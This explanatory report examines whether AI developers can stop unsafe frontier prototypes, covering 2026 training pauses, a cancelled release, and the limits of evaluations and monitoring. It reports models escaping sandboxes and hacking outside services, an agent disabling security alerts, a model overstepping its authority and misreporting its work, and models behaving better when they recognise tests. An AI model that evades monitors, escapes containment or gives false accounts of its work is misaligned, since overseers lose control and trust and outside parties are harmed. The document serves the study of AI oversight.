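# Can AI developers stop an unsafe model before it is released?

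## What does it mean to halt or cancel an AI prototype?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which the industry calls frontier models. Such a model spends weeks or months in training, testing and internal use before release, and some are never released. Until release, the model is a prototype, and its developer can still stop if it looks unsafe. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on developers' willingness to hold it back.

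Several developers stopped some part of their work on a model in 2026, and the press mostly wrote that they had "paused" or "halted" it. Those words can refer to different actions, some of which leave the model running. To tell these actions apart, readers need to know something about how a frontier model is developed.

### From data to product

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, divides AI development into stages. Developers first collect and clean a very large amount of text, images and other data. In pretraining, they run this data through a neural network, a web of simple computing units joined by connections of varying strength. Each strength is a number called a weight, and the training software adjusts the weights slightly when the model makes a mistake. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands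 of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but is not yet suited to any particular job.

Post-training makes the base model useful. Developers train it further on selected examples and through reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts it toward behaviour that scored well. The score may come from human ratings or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check. RL matters for safety even before the model is finished, because a model learning to write and run software has to do so during training. The model can also learn the wrong behaviour. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) warns of "reward hacking", where a model finds a way to score highly without achieving what the developer intended.

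Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them, rather than testing only once at the end. They then combine the model with other software (filters, web access, tools that let it carry out long tasks) and put it to use. The first users are often the company's own staff, who use it for real work before the public has access. This stage is called internal deployment. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) puts its length at roughly six months for OpenAI's GPT-4 and at least six weeks for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The period seems to have shortened over the years, though companies seldom publish exact dates. Finally, developers release the model, either to a few chosen customers or to everyone.

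Throughout training, the software saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. Engineers can resume training from a checkpoint after a fault, or go back to one if later training went wrong. A "model" in development is therefore a series of files, and there may also be variants. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic had "helpful only" snapshots of Mythos Preview, without the usual safeguards, alongside the standard version. Anyone who orders a stop has to specify which of these files the order covers.

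### Kinds of stop

People speak loosely of "killing" a prototype. The table lists the actions a developer might take, from the mildest to the most final.

| Act | What ends | How a developer can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying a start | Nothing yet; the next training stage begins later | By starting |
| Pausing a run | Training, at the latest checkpoint | By resuming from that checkpoint; the cost is time and idle chips |
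| Rolling back | Use of the most recent training; work returns to an earlier checkpoint | By going forward again, if the later checkpoint still exists |
| Withdrawing staff access | Internal deployment | By restoring permissions |
| Cancelling a release | The plan to offer that version to the public | By a new decision; the weights remain |
| Retiring the weights | All running of the model; the files stay in storage | By loading the files again |
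| Deleting the weights | The files themselves | Only by training again, if every copy is gone |

Every option above the last row leaves the dangerous model's file in existence. That may be sensible, since researchers need the model to find out what went wrong with it, but it means most stops last only as long as the company wants.

Stops can also be partial. When OpenAI announced its August 2026 pause, it had suspended RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and was still holding back its largest planned run, but smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. Anthropic's delay in November was a precaution; Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January and held back the general release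 of new advanced models. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* adds that it postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model.

Cancelling a release can be a developer's most visible step but change little inside the company. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September over safety concerns raised by its researchers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. This does not by itself end staff access to the model or prevent further training on it. Many developers set rules for such decisions in a published frontier safety framework, a policy that ties levels of dangerous ability (capability thresholds) to stronger safeguards and to decisions to stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve of these policies, lists conditions for halting deployment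 separately from conditions for halting development, and shows that some companies have only one of the two.

Even after deleting a model, the company keeps its data, code and know-how, and could train a close equivalent. Doing so from scratch would be expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. If a person or a model has already made an unauthorised copy of the weights outside the company, deleting the company's own files will not remove that copy.

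### Why a prototype can do harm before release

Things can go wrong before a model is released to the public, and "deployment" may include some of that earlier period. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define deployment as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks, which could include a company's own tasks. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of internal deployment, found that in most cases "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release. A promise to make a model safe "before deployment" therefore may or may not cover the months of internal use.

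The larger problem is that a model with tools can act on the world while it is still being tested. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, along with four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). KTVU lists further cases from the same year in which models from Anthropic, Google and Meta got into outside organisations' systems during tests. These cases show that a test can hurt people who have no part in it, although KTVU's list does not establish that all of those models were unreleased at the time.

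Internal use has its own hazards. Delaney and colleagues point out that internal models often have access to training infrastructure, security controls and the company's code, that outsiders rarely examine them, and that they tend to be more capable than any model available to the public. Such a model could interfere with the training of its successor, and an employee could misuse it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for the most dangerous level of capability, "irrespective of deployment plans".

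A halt cannot undo what a prototype has already done, either. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a small, fairly harmless example. During an internal evaluation, an unreleased model posted its solution to a public programming contest, which it should not have done. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it, and six successive record entries cite it, including one that an Anthropic model submitted.

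### Misalignment, and how developers look for it

The same episode illustrates most of the terms needed for this subject. The model could work on its own for very long periods, and OpenAI had let some staff use it under supervision. It had instructions to post its contest results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the contest's rules asked entrants to post on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the contest's rules and, over about an hour, found a way past the restrictions that should have kept it off the outside network.

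This is misalignment, a tendency to act against what developers or users intend. Confusion might explain the model's choice between two conflicting instructions. Working for an hour to get past a barrier is harder to explain that way, and OpenAI reports that earlier models gave up when they met the same obstacle. A model can be misaligned in this sense without malice or a secret plan, simply by persisting in something its developers or users don't want.

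Developers look for unsafe behaviour in two ways. An evaluation tests a model under conditions the developer chooses. For example, testers might give the model tasks in which cheating is possible and count how often it cheats. In monitoring, people or software review what a model does while it runs. For example, a program might read the log of a model's actions during a real assignment and stop the session if something looks wrong. Evaluations can find problems before the model is put to real use, but test conditions never quite match real use. A model may also recognise that it is probably being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result.

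Either method can pass an unsafe model or raise a false alarm about a safe model or a harmless action. OpenAI's existing evaluations missed the behaviour described above, and the company found it only because people were using the model while it was being monitored. OpenAI then withdrew access, wrote new tests based on the failures, retrained the model, added stronger monitoring, and restored limited access. The new monitor can pause a session when it detects a possible breach. If the user checks and finds that it was a false alarm, the work resumes.

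Reducing one of these two errors tends to increase the other. A monitor that stops everything slightly odd will miss little but interrupt constantly. OpenAI describes the first version of its safeguards as deliberately conservative and says it has since been cutting needless interruptions "without weakening the safeguards". That is hard to demonstrate, because missed detections go unseen. For the most serious alerts in training and testing, OpenAI's teams are now supposed to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

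### Four steps that all have to work

To stop unsafe prototypes reliably, a developer needs four things to go right. Someone has to detect the danger, and someone with the authority has to decide to stop. The stop then has to take effect on every copy and every running task. Finally, the replacement, whether a repaired version or a new model, has to be safe, or the company has only postponed the harm.

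Whether a developer halts a prototype depends a good deal on whether it requires evidence of safety to continue or evidence of danger to stop. Some researchers want developers to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Nuclear and aviation companies already use such documents to decide whether to go ahead. Buhl and colleagues explain that a system is presumed unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. A developer working this way would stop if it lacked good evidence of safety, even if it had no evidence of danger. Critics reply that safety cases can create false assurance, since a good one is hard to write and hard to check.

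Now suppose that a prototype really is dangerous, and that each of the four steps would succeed 90% of the time. If success at one step has no bearing on success at another, the chance that all four succeed is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656,

or about 66%. Something goes wrong in one case out of three, although no single step looks bad. Perfecting one step and leaving the others at 90% brings the total only to 73%. For the whole chain to hold 90% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 97.4% of the time.

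In reality the steps affect one another, so 66% is only one possible answer. If we know only that each step succeeds 90% of the time, the chance that all four succeed could be anywhere from 60%, if no two steps ever fail together, to 90%, if all four always fail together.

Failures are likely to coincide, for several reasons. Executives rely on test results to decide whether to halt a prototype, so an ambiguous result gives them a reason to put off halting it, particularly when a halt would be costly. Tests that missed a fault in the prototype will probably miss it in the replacement too, unless someone has changed them. OpenAI expects AI models soon to do most of its security work, including defence against other models, which it presents as a way for safeguards to keep pace with capability. That may be right, but if the defending models share the prototype's weakness, the company could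 lose detection and containment together. Above all, a more capable prototype makes every step harder, since the skill that helps it recognise a test may also help it get round a monitor or a barrier.

Success at one step can likewise make success at later steps more likely. A clear warning makes the decision easy and, as with OpenAI's long-running model, gives developers material for better tests of the repaired version. The links between steps may well improve the average result, but they may not help in the worst cases. Suppose that nine in ten dangerous prototypes are of ordinary difficulty, with a 95% chance of success at each step, and that the tenth is hard, with a 45% chance. Each step still succeeds 90% of the time on average, and all the steps succeed about 74% of the time, up from 66%. However, that rate is about 81% for the ordinary prototypes and about 4% for the hard one. These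 numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible, and a company could build up a good record of stopping prototypes from the ordinary cases alone.

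## Which models and training runs have developers stopped?

Nearly all publicly known stops took place in 2026, most of them at OpenAI and Anthropic. The stops range from holding up one kind of training for two weeks to cancelling a product shortly before launch. The details come mainly from the companies, sometimes through reporters, and the companies largely chose when to disclose them.

### OpenAI's August pause

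On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced several stops that began and ended at different times, which the press together called a pause. The first came right after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored limited code execution, then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume.

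On 7 August, OpenAI reported a second concern in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A few days of tests on Astra, then unreleased, had left the company unable to rule out "critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. A model at that level could, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them with nobody guiding each step. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and said it would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards.

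The stop that made headlines was the two-week break in RL training. The company used the time to harden its research environments, red-team them (attack them to find weaknesses), and extend its monitoring to more kinds of work. It gave no start or end date. The announcement describes the break in the past tense, so the public seems to have learned of it only after it ended.

On 18 August, the largest planned RL run was still on hold, as were many Astra jobs. Engineers had to move those jobs into more secure environments before they could resume, with priority given to safety and alignment work. The smaller-scale training continued, along with other research and work on products for customers, Fortune reported. OpenAI acknowledges in another post that the pause "did not halt all research".

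OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Its new monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing needed for whatever it monitors, and that extra computing will be needed long after the pause. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the hack.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reports that the company restarted the large run on 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. In August, OpenAI had said that it wanted to validate its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment before going ahead. In describing the restart, OpenAI mentions new safety and security requirements but does not say what evidence of alignment it had found sufficient. The post also reports good results for Astra in alignment tests, but these are weaker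 evidence about the future versions that the held-back runs were meant to train.

The exact trigger for the August pause is also unclear. *Path to Astra* says that OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face incident to harden its systems. But the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had always promised to act if capabilities got ahead of safety and alignment, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) took this as a signal that Astra was showing signs of misalignment. OpenAI's own posts emphasized Astra's hacking ability more than misalignment, and on 1 September the company called it "our most aligned model to date". Most likely, the July incident exposed weak containment and the Astra results made fixing it urgent.

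### The September pause

On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, another OpenAI model found a gap in its network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. The model was learning to search for information and was supposed to have no access to the live internet. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, so staff stopped it by hand. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes at length from the company's report.

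OpenAI called this "a lot less severe" than some of its earlier incidents, which seems fair, since the model was looking for help with a trivia-like task. But it was the first such incident since the security work that followed Hugging Face, and it undermined OpenAI's safety case, which assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The first assumption was false, and the second looks doubtful. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI later found other cases in which agents had reached outside services, and that its monitoring had underrated the seriousness of some of them.

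OpenAI's response was broader than in August. It paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and said it was defining tool use broadly. The terms of the pause still allowed it to continue with less capable models and to run the most capable ones without tools. OpenAI also decided never to resume training the model that had got out, even though the scoring in that run had correctly penalised the behaviour. A badly designed reward therefore does not explain what the model did. Mediafax reports that OpenAI planned a replacement run with extra alignment measures and tests.

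Press accounts differ on what prompted the pause. An Associated Press story, carried as KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, notes that OpenAI decided to halt development hours after disclosing a review of incidents from the summer, in which its agents exceeded their instructions while searching federal government websites. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) says OpenAI's incident report links the pause to the separate escape on 20 September. TechSpot's account is better supported, because the passage Business Standard quotes moves directly from the gap in the network controls to the decision to pause, whereas the Associated Press establishes only that one announcement followed the other. Still, OpenAI announced the wider pause several days after the escape, and bad publicity may have affected the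 timing.

NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the escape to 2 September, but Business Standard and Mediafax give 20 September, so the NDTV date is probably a typing error.

### How the September pause ended

OpenAI had decided not to resume until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and done more red-teaming. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October. For about three weeks, people relying on the company's announcements could not know that the pause had ended.

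The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports an 11-day pause, which is correct only if the count starts on 20 September, the day of the escape. OpenAI stopped only one run that day and never restarted it. If the Associated Press is right that the company decided on the wider pause on Friday 25 September, that pause lasted six days.

The main evidence for resuming came from an exercise in which OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services, and used them to leave their sandboxes (closed environments meant to contain them), move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI says it fixed these weaknesses, tightened network restrictions, and improved its monitoring and its ways of shutting models down. It had already added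 two independent layers of blocking, either of which would have prevented the September escape.

OpenAI's test of the barriers around the models was serious, and it is more credible because it found real faults, though more may remain. OpenAI concluded that none of the ways out it found was both trivially easy for agents to use and hidden from its monitors. That still allows for routes that take more effort or that the monitors would notice. Strengthening the barriers also does not make a model less inclined to look for a way through them.

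On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, said that a pilot review of some of these defences earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

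### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

While that pause was still in force, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September. OpenAI had intended to build this successor to Astra into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, where it would handle complex tasks with less human help. GPT-6.1 Astra was not the model that had escaped on 20 September, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

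Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation, or on how it told users about the work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In tests, it sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission, or used external tools when that was unsafe. It also sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had and had not done. OpenAI classed these inaccurate accounts as deceptive behaviour and found more of them than in the previous model. The two failings make each other worse, because someone who hands over a long task depends on the model's report to find out whether it overstepped.

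According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, Jain said the new model had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes hard. This improvement and the model's failings may well have a common source, because training a model to push past obstacles could also make it push past those put there on purpose. Jain described safety and alignment as involving a trade-off. Neither Rai nor NDTV Profit says how large the increase in deceptive behaviour was, so readers cannot tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of the standard.

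News reports describe OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra differently. Mint reported that OpenAI was "pausing" the release, Rai wrote that it was "shelving" the model, and *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) calls it a cancellation. Cancellation is the best word because OpenAI decided not to release this version. But none of these accounts suggests that the company deleted the weights or abandoned the underlying base model, which it can keep training. Mint adds that OpenAI is working on safety and alignment before it releases "Astra or future models". Jain also said that the bar is particularly high for models that go to users, which leaves room for a lower bar for models used only inside the company.

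### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Anthropic's own staff used the model during that time, for at least six weeks before any release, so the decision restricted public sales more than it stopped the model's use.

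Anthropic made some narrower stops in the summer. At the end of August, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, for several weeks. Axios reports that in the middle of that month the company had said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. The two statements seem slightly inconsistent, but they can both be true if Anthropic used "pause" in the earlier statement to mean a general halt.

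Anthropic's largest announced stop is the delay in pretraining its next frontier model, which Amodei made public on 30 November. The company postponed the start by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow more time to protect its model weights and improve alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, including some senior technical leaders, and set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei argued that six weeks is a substantial delay when only a few months often separate the leading American companies.

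He announced a more unusual restriction at the same time. Each time Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model to develop more capable successors. The model can still do alignment, security and safety work during those two weeks. The effect will depend largely on how the company classifies each project, because a method for making models more reliable, for example, could count as either safety or capabilities research.

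The evidence is weakest for Meta. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said in September that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry did not need to slow down, so the example also supported his argument.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Trigger given | What stopped | What continued | Length | Condition for resuming | Outside confirmation |
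|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview, February–June 2026 | Unclear | General release | Internal use | About four months | Unclear | Outsiders could see that general release had not happened |
| OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Hugging Face incident; Astra's cyber ability | RL on deployment-bound models; largest RL run; many Astra jobs | Smaller training runs and evaluations, other research, product work | Two weeks for RL; until 28 August for the largest run; some smaller runs longer | Validated safeguards and more evidence of alignment | Of the incident, but not of the pause |
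| Anthropic, July–August 2026 | Unclear | External cyber evaluations; higher-risk RL environments | Other training | Several weeks | Unclear | None known |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Escape on 20 September; some press accounts stress government websites | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | By implication, less capable models and use without tools | 6 or 11 days, depending on the starting date | Gap closed and more red-teaming done | None known |
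| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Acting beyond its authority; inaccurate reports to users | Planned October release | Work on later models | Permanent for this version | None for this version | Outsiders can see whether it appears, but not the test results |
| Meta, Muse model, reported September 2026 | Safety and security concerns | Release | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | None known |
| Anthropic, next frontier model, November 2026 | Precaution; no incident | Start of pretraining | Sales of existing models; safety work | At least six weeks | Higher safety and security standards, which Anthropic judges | Partial: the company also told investors |

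### What outsiders can confirm

The last column is weak because training runs take place inside a company's own data centres, and no outside victim can report whether they have stopped. By contrast, when a model attacks someone else's system, the victim may notice and speak up, as Hugging Face's chief executive did to Fortune. Independent researchers sometimes find traces as well. KQED reports that Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, saw agents that appeared to come from OpenAI try and fail to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

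Anthropic's pretraining delay is the best-supported training halt on the list, and the evidence comes from a critic, Tech Trenches. It points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when training begins. But it also notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" on 26 October, in the document it filed before selling shares to the public. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that the company postponed something. Anthropic is still the only source for the exact dates and the reasons.

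The larger gap in the list is stops that nobody announced. A developer that quietly abandons a dangerous prototype may leave no public trace, so the list could understate how cautious companies are. A developer that should have stopped but didn't also has little reason to disclose it. The seven known cases are not enough to calculate a success rate, because nobody outside the companies knows how many dangerous prototypes there were.

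Outsiders can sometimes see that a model has disappeared but not why. Anthropic said in 2024 that it would release Claude 3.5 Opus later that year, then removed that promise from its website. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* sets out the competing explanations. In an article about disappointing results from large training runs, Bloomberg reported that the timetable had slipped. The research firm SemiAnalysis claimed that the model had performed well, and that Anthropic had kept it in-house to generate training data for a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and help score the smaller model's answers. Cost would explain that choice. Anthropic charged $75 per million tokens (short chunks of text) of output from its earlier large model and $15 for Sonnet, so it had little reason to sell the large model if the small one could do most of the same work.

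Neither explanation involves safety. But a company could present a commercial decision as a cautious one, or present a safety decision as commercial to avoid alarming its customers. If SemiAnalysis is right, the case also shows that an unreleased model can affect the public through the products it helps to train.

### Claims to be the first

Two claims about OpenAI's August pause need qualifying. Fortune described the pause as the first time that OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development over safety concerns. A commentator quoted by the newsletter thezvi called OpenAI the first company to slow down for safety intentionally, "at least publicly".

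In July 2025 Altman had already delayed the imminent release of an OpenAI open model, which anybody could download and run. The delay was indefinite, to allow more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. Liberal.gr's *OpenAI*, a Greek report based on TechCrunch, says he did this because the company cannot take the weights back once they are public. OpenAI had also "paused", in its own word, internal deployment of its long-running model after the problems described earlier. Anthropic's hold on Mythos also began months before August.

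All of these were stops on release or use, so they don't contradict Fortune's claim if "development" means training. OpenAI's August pause may well be the first halt to frontier training that any company publicly attributed to safety. Nobody can say whether it was the first made for safety reasons, because a company could easily stop a run without telling anyone.

### Suspicions of commercial motive

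The sharpest criticism concerns Anthropic's timing. Amodei announced the pretraining delay 11 days after the company's shares began trading on 19 November, and the shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines. Tech Trenches regards the announcement as the latest example of AI companies advertising their products by describing how dangerous they are, which it says they have done since 2019. It observes that the products that bring in money were released on schedule, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November, shortly before the share sale. It says Anthropic delayed only a training run that outsiders cannot see and the general release of some newer models.

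Some of this argument is persuasive, particularly the point that a company gives up little visible revenue by delaying a model that would not have been ready for months. The share price is weaker evidence, because a major stock index was adding Anthropic that same day, which forced some funds to buy, and Tech Trenches concedes that it cannot separate the two effects. The October filing supports the argument in one respect, since it shows that the delay was not new by the end of November. But in that filing Anthropic presented the delay to investors as a risk, warning that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue, which would be an odd way to advertise.

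Axios noted in August that OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares, so its pauses could raise the same suspicion. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain as publicity, since OpenAI lost a product planned for October and the news broke the day before its annual developer conference. But a company that cared only about sales might also have cancelled it, because customers do not want to pay for a model that goes beyond its instructions and then misreports what it did.

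## Can a developer detect an unsafe prototype in time?

OpenAI's testers found GPT-6.1 Astra's faults before its planned release. Another prototype attacked Hugging Face, but OpenAI didn't discover this until July, a week after the attack ended. A developer can learn that a model is unsafe by testing what it can do, testing how it tends to behave, or monitoring it while it runs. Each method misses some kinds of danger, and all of them can become less reliable as models become more capable.

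### Where warnings come from

Capability evaluations measure whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers run them on checkpoints during training and again before release, often with safeguards switched off to measure the model's full ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reports that the model has abilities relevant to known chemical and biological weapons but not to new ones. Anthropic noted that Opus 5.5 had not improved on several weaknesses that the company considered disqualifying in an earlier model.

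Results like these seldom show clearly whether a model has crossed a threshold. One of Anthropic's capability thresholds is reached when AI doubles the pace of the company's own AI research. METR estimated the speed-up at 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi argues that Anthropic therefore could not confidently place its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, below the threshold. METR's estimate was for a different internal model, but thezvi considers the two reasonably close in ability.

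Behavioural evaluations measure what a model tends to do, such as how often it cheats when it can. Developers also run them on checkpoints, ideally both before staff get access and before release. Anthropic says its tests of this kind look for harmful actions a model might try if it had the chance, and do not estimate how often the chance would arise. So a score of 3% does not mean that 3% of real tasks will go wrong. The tests also cover only situations that somebody thought of.

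OpenAI gives AI agents a large computing budget to search for faults in other models. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that these agents found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that were in their way, tried to leave a closed environment to recover lost data, and fabricated records without telling the user.

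Monitoring can start during training, earlier than most tests, because the model is already acting then. It can continue through evaluations and internal deployment. The monitoring software reads the model's actions and often its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. The software can miss a danger because nobody has turned it on for that kind of work, because the reasoning doesn't reveal the danger, or because the model interferes with the monitoring. Infobae reports that a user told an OpenAI agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent turned off security alerts because it took the instruction to include notifications from the monitoring system.

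### Why rare failures get through

Suppose that a prototype does something dangerous in a fraction q of its tasks, and that testers give it n tasks like the ones it will meet in real use. If the tasks are independent of one another, the chance that none goes wrong is (1 − q)^n, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

If a model fails once in 10,000 tasks on average, testers have a 9.5% chance of seeing the failure in 1,000 tests. They would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance.

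The same formula shows how high the failure rate could still be after n tests without a failure. Setting (1 − q)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) ≈ −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so q is about 3/n. Statisticians call this approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate the rule of three. A thousand clean tests are therefore compatible with a failure rate as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million real tasks.

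In the summer of 2026, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations and found three cases in which models had reached real systems, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. That is about one in 47,000 runs, so a sample of 1,000 would have had about a 2% chance of including any of them.

The runs were not really independent, though. Irregular, an outside testing firm, said that the incidents its customers disclosed came from one fault in one evaluation scenario. The chance of a failure was presumably much higher than one in 47,000 in that scenario, and may have been close to zero elsewhere. The formula therefore overstates how much testers learn from running a thousand variations on ten scenarios.

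Testers can improve their odds of finding failures by testing situations that make them more likely. Anthropic built more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and a model could solve most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A few hundred tests are enough to find failures that common, but nobody can convert the results into a failure rate for ordinary work.

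An unsafe tendency can be much harder to detect in the finished product than in the bare model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test, written after the incident, of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. If a failure appears in 5% of tests on the bare model, about 60 tests will probably reveal it. If the product's software cuts the rate to 0.05%, testers need about 6,000. Developers can therefore find the tendency with fewer tests on the bare model, but those tests are more dangerous because the model runs without the product's restraints.

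### When a model recognises the test

More tests do not help if the model behaves differently whenever it is being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, examined this problem in September 2025. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues taught two OpenAI models written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information, and trained them to reason about the rules before acting. They then ran 26 evaluations with more than 180 test environments. The rate of covert actions in one of the models, o3, fell from 13% to 0.4%.

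This looks like a large improvement, but the models often remarked in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. When the researchers varied this awareness, covert actions became rarer when the models thought they were being tested and more common when they did not. Part of the improvement could therefore have come from better recognition of tests. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) confirms that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

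Newer models recognise tests more often. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with different safeguards, voiced suspicion of being in an evaluation more than any other recent Claude model. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic considers their real-world behaviour harder to predict as a result. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found the same ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

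A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so Anthropic looks at its internal activity. An investigator reviews each transcript using interpretability tools, which translate some of that activity into readable concepts, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model's awareness of the test seems to have affected something it did. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) takes these figures from the company's system card and objects that the card leaves out the most useful fact, which is whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, and by how much.

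A small outside experiment suggests that Fable 5.2 behaves better when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut, and in some runs added a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice spent only a couple of days on the work, used one environment for this comparison, and calls the results very tentative. Still, they make it harder to interpret the fall in sandbox escapes from 39% for Mythos 5 to 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. The newer model may be much better behaved, better at noticing a sandbox that looks like a trap, or both.

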